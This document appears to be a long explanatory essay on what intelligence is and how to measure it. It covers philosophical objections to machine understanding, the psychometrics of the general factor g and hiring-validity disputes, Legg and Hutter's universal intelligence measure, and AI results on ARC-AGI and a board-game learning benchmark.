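The philosopher John Haugeland made a riskier argument in the 1970s, because it implied that computers would fail at something. He held that they could not understand ordinary language because they "don't give a damn". According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes, he reasoned that many stories make sense only to someone who sees why an event is shameful or embarrassing for the people in it. He thought this required a self that events can enlarge or diminish, which computers lack. His test case was translation, where he argued that a translator has to recognise the embarrassment in an episode to put it into German.

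Current language models can explain why an anecdote is embarrassing and translate it accordingly. Recognising embarrassment probably doesn't require a self, since a model can learn to do it from human writing. The alternative is that these models have selves, which few people believe. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends a version of the argument in which any understanding requires care and the capacity to take responsibility. The translation example doesn't count against this version, but unless its defenders specify what a system that cannot take responsibility will get wrong, it yields no predictions, like Searle's argument.

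Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing at the University of Toronto, did say what would go wrong. Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, calls the calculation at which computers excel "reckoning". Judgment is dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, that suits the situation. He gave an example in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, which Scientific American published in 2019. If his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that an earthquake had begun, because he holds his perceptions accountable to a world in which cups don't leap. His argument has four premises:

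1. Genuine intelligence requires judgment.
2. Judgment requires a system to check its picture of the world against the world, and to replace its way of dividing things up if that way fails.
3. Only a system that cares about the truth, and is vulnerable to what happens, can do this.
4. Existing AI systems care about nothing and have nothing at stake.

He concluded that they are not genuinely intelligent, and that more data and faster processors would not make them so.

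The second premise describes behaviour, so we can test it. An experimenter could enter a patient's age as 340 in a spreadsheet and see whether an agent questions the entry or averages it with the rest. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and a friend of Smith's, thinks AI systems still can't deal reliably with the unexpected. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, she recalls a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

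The third premise is the doubtful one. Engineers can train a system to question odd data without making it vulnerable to anything, and people with a lot at stake often fail to check. A New York lawyer who commented on Mitchell's essay complained of court filings that cited cases an AI system had made up. Smith would have stressed that the system had nothing to lose, but the attorneys, who had clients and reputations to lose, hadn't checked the references either.

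When a machine does fail as Smith predicted, a lack of examples may explain the failure just as well as a lack of concern. The driverless car that tried to get around the highway patrol may have had too little training on closed freeways. If more training fixes such failures while the machine still has nothing at stake, the lack of examples was the better explanation. Smith's account becomes more plausible if the failures keep appearing in new situations after each fix.

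In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023) objects that Smith's idea of judgment is highly idealised. She thinks it may be the right standard for intelligence, but that it gives less guidance than he supposed on when and how to use AI. Smith himself claimed judgment only for people at their best, and a hospital choosing between a machine and an exhausted night shift doesn't have people at their best to choose.

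Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation called for judgment, which would mean overestimating machines. He also feared that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect no more than reckoning from one another. That could happen even if everyone understood what machines can do.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

In *Turing's Mistake*, a book published in July 2026, the computer scientist Peter Denning argues against treating human intelligence as computation. Denning (2026) claims that human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, and that machines can never have it. He blames Turing for the belief that intelligence can exist without a body. In a review titled *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?*, Sandle (2026) takes the book's central question to be which parts of human intelligence people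 should not mistake for computation.

Denning's answer includes common sense, everyday dealings with other people and things, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and culture. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, quotes his argument that a computer can work only on what someone or something has encoded in a physical form, and that tacit knowledge resists encoding, so no computer can have it. His evidence includes Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, still not enough to make expert systems into experts.

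Cyc is good evidence that people can't write common sense down as propositions. Denning's argument depends on the much stronger claim that no machine can acquire common sense in any way. Trained neural networks already hold, in physical form, skills that nobody put into words. Denning seems to allow for something like this, since he expects artificial neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot understand. He must then explain why this knowledge could never do what human tacit knowledge does.

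Denning predicts that larger language models will not achieve the aim of the Turing test. GPT-4.5 had already passed the five-minute version, although he could insist on a longer and harder one. He also observes that a virtuoso violinist can't tell a pupil how to play beautifully, which suggests that a robot will play badly. But he adds that even a robot that could imitate skilled players would not grasp how the musician feels. A concert could disprove the claim about playing but not the claim about feeling, which has no bearing on how well the robot plays.

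### Decisions that machines should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. He later argued that some tasks should stay with human beings however good computers became. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, read this as a claim that computers can't reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*, repeating that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer might become. But he argued that a computer's experience of the world would always differ from a person's, so its intelligence would remain "alien" to some human concerns.

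In his 1976 book, which David Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes, Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, some of them perhaps correct. He thought that people still ought not to give them such tasks, because a computer would reach its decisions on grounds that no human being should accept. According to Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum had also warned in 1972 that if no human being is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody can dispute it as right or wrong.

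In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) reduced the book to a short argument with two premises. The first is that it is wrong to cause others to treat people as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language. The conclusion is that people should not give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan thought the moral premise was hard to apply, since it is right, for example, to treat voters as anonymous in an election. He also warned that, taken to extremes, the argument would mean preferring the worst human decision-maker to the best program. He thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show its reasoning, and if the manager using it understood that reasoning and was willing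 to overrule it.

The premise about understanding predicts that computers will make mistakes, but Weizenbaum's conclusion doesn't depend on them. McCarthy asked what could be wrong with psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders but does too much harm. He feared that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects. An excellent cure rate would not answer this objection, though a study of how patients came to see themselves might. Similarly, a defendant may accept that a computer would be right more often and still want a human judge, who can be asked to justify the sentence and must live with having passed it. Weizenbaum's argument is therefore no reason to lower an estimate of AI capability, and it would still apply if the estimate rose.

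### What the word "superhuman" takes for granted

Weizenbaum worried about how people see themselves as well as what they might delegate to computers. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he objected to a colleague's description of the brain as "merely a meat machine". He thought this picture left no room for a person with values of their own, and asked how anyone could insult a machine.

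Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, makes a related objection to calling AI "superhuman". *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) describes her exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI. She asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio asked in return what would stop a silicon machine from performing any computation the brain performs, if the brain is a machine.

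Vallor's argument starts from definitions. For decades, researchers defined artificial general intelligence as equality with the human mind, and IBM's definition still mentions a self-aware consciousness. Bengio now calls an AI system superhuman if it outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks", and OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Vallor replies that outperforming people at tasks makes a machine *more than human* only if being human consists in performing tasks. Colossus, a British computer of the Second World War, broke codes faster than people could. A machine that beats people at thousands of tasks is a far more versatile Colossus, and calling it superhuman assumes that a person is also a versatile machine for completing tasks.

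Vallor rejects that view of people. People also act playfully, courageously, compassionately and justly, and she insists these words describe something real. She thinks the rhetoric of superhuman AI leads people to forget this. When she tells an audience that ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, with no experience of what its words refer to, someone usually answers, in all seriousness, "But so are we."

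Mollick (2024), in *Superhuman?*, uses the word more modestly, calling AI superhuman at a job if it does the job better than most people, or even most experts. One of his examples is debating, where people were 87 per cent more likely to come round to the assigned view when they argued with an AI than with an average human. Using the word this way implies nothing about what people essentially are, just as calling a crane's strength superhuman doesn't imply that people exist to lift things. Vallor's argument therefore doesn't apply to this use.

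Her objection is stronger against definitions of *general* intelligence as valuable work, because these are meant to cover all of intelligence. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024) has a separate reason to reject them. He imagines taking a language model to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery. It could offer advice, but it couldn't milk the cows, harvest the wheat or fight the enemy, and that economy could support only a few advisers. Under an economic definition, the same system would therefore count as highly intelligent in one century but not in another.

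Some of the qualities Vallor lists as missing, such as empathy and moral intelligence, should show in behaviour, for instance in how a doctor breaks bad news. Anyone who thinks machines lack them can therefore look for the difference. Conscious experience, also on her list, may not show in behaviour at all. To the extent that her argument rests on experience, OpenAI could accept it and change only the name of its goal.

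### More than output

Functionalists don't think intelligence is only output either. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse perfectly by looking up replies, but most people deny that it would be intelligent, because it wouldn't work anything out. Researchers can examine what goes on inside a real machine. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether language models rely on superficial statistics or form internal structures specific enough to compare with human understanding. The answer also matters for capability, because a system that works out its replies should handle new questions better.

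Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, thinks that no list of capacities can define intelligence. Feser (2026) distinguishes a thing's essence from the features that follow from it. Heavy water, for example, shares features with ordinary water but has a different essence. He argues that capacities for mathematics, language and science likewise follow from human intelligence but are not its essence. On his view, immaturity or brain damage can block these capacities in a being that is still intelligent, and a machine may produce the same output without being intelligent.

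Immaturity and brain damage are a problem for anyone who equates intelligence with what a person produces. But to extend the argument to machines, Feser also has to say what the essence of intelligence is and why machines lack it. If that essence never affects what a system does, engineers and employers can ignore it when they estimate capability, though it might still matter to someone deciding how to treat the system.

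There is some reason to be wary of how philosophers have chosen the quality they treat as essential to intelligence. Larry Hauser points out in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* that they once denied minds to animals because animals could not do things like mathematics. Many now deny minds to machines because machines lack emotion and sense perception, which animals have. Feeling may well belong in a full description of human intelligence, but those who add it now should be able to explain what it contributes besides excluding machines.

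## Is general intelligence in people one measurable capacity?

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, tried to study intelligence without first deciding what was essential to it. In *General Intelligence* (1904), he took several things that people already called intelligence, such as success in exams, teachers' impressions of who was bright, and common sense outside school, and measured how strongly they correlated. The view that general intelligence is a single capacity, which people have in different amounts, still rests largely on the pattern of correlations he found.

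He measured the pattern with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. If the children who do well in French also tend to do well in mathematics, the two subjects correlate positively. A correlation of 1 would mean that marks in one subject predict marks in the other exactly, and 0 would mean that they don't help predict them.

### Spearman's two schools

Spearman obtained the class rankings in four subjects at a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow, and adjusted them for age. He added a ranking of musical talent and a test of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. Because music lessons sharpen the ear, he calculated the correlations for pitch using only the 22 boys who took them.

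| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have since found it in many countries and with many kinds of test. Latin and algebra might have correlated negatively, since a boy who spent his evenings on Latin had less time for algebra.

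Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function", though he allowed that it might be a group of functions. He also believed that errors of measurement were hiding how strong the connection was. If two measures correlate at *r*₁₂, and repeated attempts at each correlate with one another at *r*₁₁ and *r*₂₂, his estimate of the true correlation is

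*r*₁₂ / √(*r*₁₁*r*₂₂).

He applied the formula to 24 children at a village school in Berkshire, whom he had tested on pitch, shades of grey and weights. It gave a correlation of about 1 between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination, and he inferred that they were the same thing. To check his reasoning, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, because both often missed, but the formula correctly gave 1.00.

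The formula is sound, but 24 children are too few to support his inference about intelligence. The three sensory tests correlated with one another at an average of 0.25. If that average had been 0.40, which could easily happen with such a small group, the corrected figure would have been about 0.8.

### Extracting a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of what a set of test scores share. When the test-takers are people, psychologists call it *g*. The simplest way to find it is to compute the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people.

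Suppose that *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, and that we rescale each test to have a variance of 1. The total variance is then *k*. Since no test stands out, the best sum gives them equal weights. Adding up the scores gives a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, and dividing by *k*, to keep the weights to a standard size, leaves 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The component's share of the total variance is therefore

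(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

With five tests that correlate at 0.4, the share is (1 + 1.6)/5, or 52 per cent. If the five tests were uncorrelated, it would still be 20 per cent, because each test makes up a fifth of the total. Spearman's six measures correlate at an average of 0.61, so their share is about 68 per cent.

A general factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's test scores, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, also found a general factor in the scores of 591 language models. They put the average correlation between human tests at 0.45 to 0.50, which for ten tests implies a share of 50 to 55 per cent. The share restates the average correlation, so we shouldn't count it as further evidence for a general ability.

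Better evidence comes from how well one factor reproduces the whole table of correlations. Factor analysis sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test, then gives each test a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If a single factor explains everything the tests share, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's table, six loadings come close to reproducing fifteen correlations. Classics has a loading of about 0.96 and French 0.88, which predicts a correlation of 0.84, and he observed 0.83. For pitch and music, the loadings of 0.67 and 0.65 predict 0.44, and he observed 0.40.

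The factor also depends surprisingly little on the choice of tests. Krakauer cites work from 2004 in which separately built sets of tests, meant to measure different abilities, gave general factors that correlated above 0.95, so someone who scores high on *g* in one set will almost certainly score high on it in another.

### Carroll's hierarchy

However, one factor seldom explains everything. Spearman himself found an exception when he compared two kinds of Latin work with two kinds of French work. What the Latin exercises shared correlated at only 0.86 with what the French exercises shared, so each language also involved something specific to it.

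Later psychologists found many such clusters. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll reviewed a large number of factor analyses and arranged human abilities in three layers. Narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits, are at the bottom. They cluster into broad abilities, which also correlate with one another, and *g* is at the top. The current version of the hierarchy, which one definition of artificial general intelligence uses as its list of abilities, has about sixteen broad abilities. Ilić and Gignac pick out seven as the most studied:

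- fluid reasoning, for solving unfamiliar problems
- comprehension and knowledge, such as vocabulary
- short-term memory
- visual processing, such as turning a shape in the mind
- quantitative knowledge
- processing speed
- reading and writing

Two people with the same *g* can have quite different strengths. A single score is a fair summary of a person's results, but it leaves out information that may matter when choosing a navigator or a proofreader.

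### What the scores predict

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity among the outcomes that *g* predicts. Job performance has caused the most argument. For years the standard estimate of its correlation with general ability was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and estimated the correlation at 0.22.

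If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that someone in the top half on the test has a 67 per cent chance of being in the top half for job performance. At 0.22 the chance is 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation.

All these estimates depend on corrections to the raw figures, and the correction for range restriction is the one in dispute. A firm that hires only high scorers ends up with employees whose scores are much alike, so the scores say little about which of them works best, even if they would have separated good applicants from bad ones. If scores vary *U* times as much among applicants as among employees, a standard formula converts the correlation *r* among employees into

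*rU* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*U*²).

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that researchers had taken *U* from studies of applicants whom employers chose with the test, then applied it to every study. But about 80 per cent of the studies tested people who already had the job, and their employers had usually chosen them in some other way. These people's scores should vary nearly as much as applicants' scores, so the correction was too large.

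Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that current employees are a restricted group too, because weak ones leave and strong ones are promoted. They point out that Hunter calculated his correction from recorded scores in an American government testing programme, where the spread across all workers was about 1.5 times the spread within a typical job. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries*, answer with an estimate that applicants' scores vary only 6 per cent more than employees', based on a newer set of studies from the same programme that is about as large as Hunter's. Hunter's *U* of 1.5 raises a raw correlation of 0.25 to 0.36, while a *U* of 1.06 raises it to 0.26.

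The newer data favour the lower estimates. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, also find that earlier work overpredicted, and they attribute the error to using national norms instead of the spread among local applicants. The argument continues, though, and several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

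Another reply concerns how performance is measured, since most of the studies rely on supervisors' ratings. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) report that one family of reasoning tests correlated at 0.17 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.46 with scores on simulated work tasks. These are raw figures, so disputes about corrections can't explain the gap. Sackett and colleagues accept that their conclusion applies only to supervisors' ratings. A simulation is a kind of test, which may account for some of the higher figure. A supervisor sees months of ordinary work, including whether someone is helpful and turns up on time, but may have favourites. Tests of *g* seem considerably better at predicting whether people can do a task than at predicting what a manager thinks of them.

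### Gardner and Sternberg

Two well-known critics think *g* covers too little. Howard Gardner proposed in 1983 that there are several separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. Robert Sternberg argued in 1985 that ordinary tests concentrate on analysis and neglect creative and practical intelligence.

Gardner can point to people with a striking gift in only one area. Spearman knew of one, the best musician at the preparatory school, who was far from the top intellectually. But music still correlated at 0.63 with classics, more strongly than with the ability to tell notes apart. A correlation that high allows for exceptions but is hard to reconcile with a separate musical intelligence. Gardner's case is stronger for bodily skill, which the usual tests hardly measure. Even there, Cucina and Hayes report a corrected correlation of 0.27 between reasoning and accuracy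 with a handgun among 14,892 people. This weak correlation suggests that aiming is mostly a different ability from reasoning, though the two are related.

The revised hiring figures give some support to Sternberg's practical intelligence, since tests of job knowledge predict supervisors' ratings at 0.40 and tests of general ability at 0.31. However, job knowledge correlates at about 0.50 with general ability, because people who score high on *g* tend to learn a job more thoroughly.

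### A general factor without a general ability

Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson accepted the correlations but not the explanation. He suggested that the mind contains many small, independent abilities, that each test draws on a sample of them, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

A small example shows how this works. Imagine six abilities, numbered 1 to 6, which vary equally from person to person and have no connection with one another. A person's score on each of four tests is the sum of three of them:

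| Test | Abilities it draws on |
|---|---|
| Words | 1, 2, 3 |
| Numbers | 1, 4, 5 |
| Shapes | 2, 4, 6 |
| Memory | 3, 5, 6 |

Each test draws on three abilities and shares exactly one of them with each other test, so every pair of tests correlates at 1/3. By the formula above, the first component accounts for (1 + 3 × 1/3)/4, or 50 per cent, of the variance, which is in the middle of the usual human range. Yet no ability contributes to more than two of the tests, and a person's score on the general factor is just the total of the six abilities.

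The same model can explain why separately built sets of tests agree. A second psychologist might build four tests from abilities 4, 5 and 6; 2, 3 and 6; 1, 3 and 5; and 1, 2 and 4. The general factor would again be the total of all six abilities, so it would correlate perfectly with the first set's general factor. Some tests in the first set unrealistically share no abilities with some in the second, but a larger pool of abilities would avoid this. Agreement above 0.95 is therefore good evidence that *g* is a stable measurement, but it does little to show that *g* is a single ability.

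The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests, which should draw on few abilities, have high loadings on *g*. They added that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the tasks look alike, and that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) are unsure how robust those findings are.

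Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a modern version of Thomson's idea. It gives a special role to executive processes, such as keeping attention on the task, because a wide range of tests require them. Other processes are specific to one area, such as language or spatial thinking. Together, the two kinds of process explain why tests form clusters as well as a general factor. The theory is closer to Spearman's than Thomson's was, because executive processes are fairly general, but there are several of them and none is general intelligence by itself.

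Van der Maas and colleagues prefer a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, for example, and so learns to reason better, which in turn makes new words easier to learn. They borrowed the equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ, summing over all *j* ≠ *i*.

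Here *x*ᵢ is the level of one ability, *a*ᵢ its rate of growth, *K*ᵢ the limit it would reach alone, and *M*ᵢⱼ how strongly ability *j* raises it. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. Suppose there are only two abilities, their limits vary equally and independently, and each gains a fifth of a point for every point of the other. Their final levels then correlate at 2(0.2)/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.38, even though the model started with no general ability.

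Gilles Gignac argued that mutualism should make the general factor grow stronger through childhood, whereas it appears stable from age three. Van der Maas and Kan dispute that the model implies this. Correlations measured on a single occasion can't settle whether mutualism or a single factor is the right explanation, because mutualism in which all abilities help each other equally predicts the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

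### An index or a cause?

Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish two interpretations of *g* by comparing it to temperature and to an economic index. If someone carries a dozen thermometers from room to room, their readings will rise and fall together. A factor analysis of the readings would recover the temperature, which causes them. An economic index also summarises many figures that tend to move together, but it doesn't cause any of them. Spearman's followers treat *g* like temperature, while in Thomson's model and in mutualism it is an index.

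An index can still be very useful. An employer who wants to predict how quickly trainees will learn doesn't need to know whether *g* is one thing or the total of many. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to raise or explain intelligence. If *g* is a cause, increasing it should improve every ability that depends on it, but if it is an index, a course that improves only memory will raise a person's total without improving their reasoning.

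After more than a century, researchers still haven't agreed on what such a cause would be, though they have proposed mental energy, processing speed, working memory and a particular brain network. So there is much stronger evidence that *g* is a reliable and moderately predictive measure than that people have one general capacity.

Even a proven cause would explain only why people differ. Van der Maas and colleagues note that someone may know that training accounts for much of the difference between chess players and still have no idea how anybody plays chess. Correlations also don't measure the overall level of ability. If everyone's abilities doubled, every correlation would stay the same. And an ability that everyone has to the same degree cannot correlate with anything. Spearman's table therefore leaves out things that all the boys at his preparatory school could do, such as recognise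 their teacher, follow a spoken question and walk around the desks to the blackboard.

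## Can intelligence be defined without reference to human beings?

A scale built from differences between those boys can't place a machine that lacks something they all had. To place such a machine, researchers need a definition of intelligence that isn't based on how people differ. Some have tried to define intelligence without reference to people, while others have used a typical adult as the standard.

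### Reward in every computable world

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, went furthest in leaving people out. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, in their theory, is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, so a person, a dog or a chess program would qualify. Its universal intelligence is

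Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summing over every environment *μ* in *E*.

- *π* is the agent, described by what it would do after any possible history.
- *μ* is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
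- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, the definition would still need some other unequal weighting, because equal weights across infinitely many environments would make the sum infinite.

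The weights also depend on the reference machine, which is roughly a choice of programming language. Suppose a maze has a complexity of 3 and a card game has a complexity of 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. On a different reference machine, the two complexities might be reversed, which would swap the weights.

| | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score if the maze is simpler | Score if the card game is simpler |
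|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.106 | 0.8/32 + 0.2/8 = 0.050 |
| Agent Q | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.075 | 0.4/32 + 0.8/8 = 0.113 |

P is more intelligent on one machine and Q on the other, although neither agent has changed. The usual defence is that a translator program of some fixed length, say *c* bits, converts programs for one machine into programs for the other, so no complexity can change by more than *c*. A change of that size matters little when complexities run to millions of bits, but it can multiply a weight by 2^*c*, and in the table two bits were enough to reverse the ranking.

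Jan Leike and Hutter showed how serious this is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that maximises expected reward under these weights and therefore gets the highest possible score. With a badly chosen reference machine, AIXI behaves absurdly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "dogmatic" choice that makes AIXI follow any given routine, as long as the routine's expected rewards don't get too close to zero. This choice gives a high weight to worlds where any departure from the routine ends all reward, so AIXI never risks finding out whether it lives in one. Under that choice, an agent that mindlessly follows the routine gets the highest possible intelligence score.

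*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making AIXI explore more can alleviate its failure to learn. This improves the agent, but P and Q would still change places. One could instead choose a reference machine on which the things people find simple have short programs, but that would make people the standard again.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, underestimating a person or a machine means expecting it to earn less weighted reward than it would. Nobody can check this exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore approximates the score to get a practical test. The definition may also undervalue human abilities. An environment that contains other people probably takes a very long program to describe, so skill at comforting a friend would add almost nothing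 to anyone's score.

### Skill, and what it took to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected to measuring intelligence by performance at all. Given enough practice or built-in knowledge, an unintelligent system can become skilled at almost any fixed task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some averaging over tasks, the idea is

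efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the learner knew beforehand, experience is what it then learns from, and generalisation difficulty is how much the final test differs from the practice. Suppose two people, both with priors of 2, reach the same standard at a card game with a difficulty of 12. One needed 4 units of experience and the other 22. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives efficiencies of 12/6 = 2 and 12/24 = 0.5, so the first person is four times as efficient.

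*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Chollet's full definition uses the same mathematics of program length as Legg and Hutter's, so its quantities are equally hard to compute. His practical substitute was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that need little prior knowledge beyond basics such as counting and recognising objects.

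ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. Most of the AI scores below come from its *Results*, but the lower figure for ARC-AGI-3 comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Version | Task | People | Best AI score by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | ARC Prize has published no data of its own | 98.5% |
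| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with more complex rules | At least two people solved every task within two attempts | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Play an unfamiliar game with no instructions or stated goal | People can solve every game | 100% or 81.2%, depending on the set-up |

AI systems improved quickly on the second version. When ARC Prize (2025) launched it in March 2025, the best systems had single-digit scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent, at about $0.20 a task. The 2026 winner, which also had to run offline, scored 91.25 per cent.

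ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to Chollet's definition because its score depends on how many actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. The reference point for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9 per cent when the software also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels in the second set-up at maximum effort, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

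ARC Prize found that once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it usually needed about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games.

The comparison looks different if the resource is money. Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or roughly $18 a completed game. At that rate, the cost of Astra's run would have paid people for about a thousand completed games, many more than the test contains. But cost depends heavily on method. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that the costs of ARC systems with similar accuracy differed by more than a thousandfold. Frieder's system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, running for nine hours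 on one graphics processor. It learnt each test game, without training on any of them, by keeping files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out.

A count of actions also leaves out priors, one of the two terms in Chollet's denominator. A language model starts a new game after training on more text than anyone could read, while a person starts after a childhood of play. Keeping the games secret prevents a model from memorising solutions, but it doesn't make the starting points equal. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that the best models can learn small, rule-bound worlds from less experience than most people need, but weaker evidence that they are more intelligent by Chollet's full definition.

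*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that such tests may measure skill at one class of puzzle. ARC Prize partly agrees. It doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, and it points out that the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The next version of the test, planned for early 2027, is meant to assess whether systems can come up with new ideas.

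### Getting better with practice

Many human skills take weeks to learn. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this slower learning with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game played mostly with cards. A player gets ten playthroughs of the opening section, each of which takes an experienced person two to four hours. The score is the better of the last two playthroughs, with a maximum of 21 objectives. Models have to keep notes to remember what they learn.

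Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Models' scores stayed roughly flat however often they played, and were far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. Players lose cards from their deck when they play carelessly. Two leading models lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

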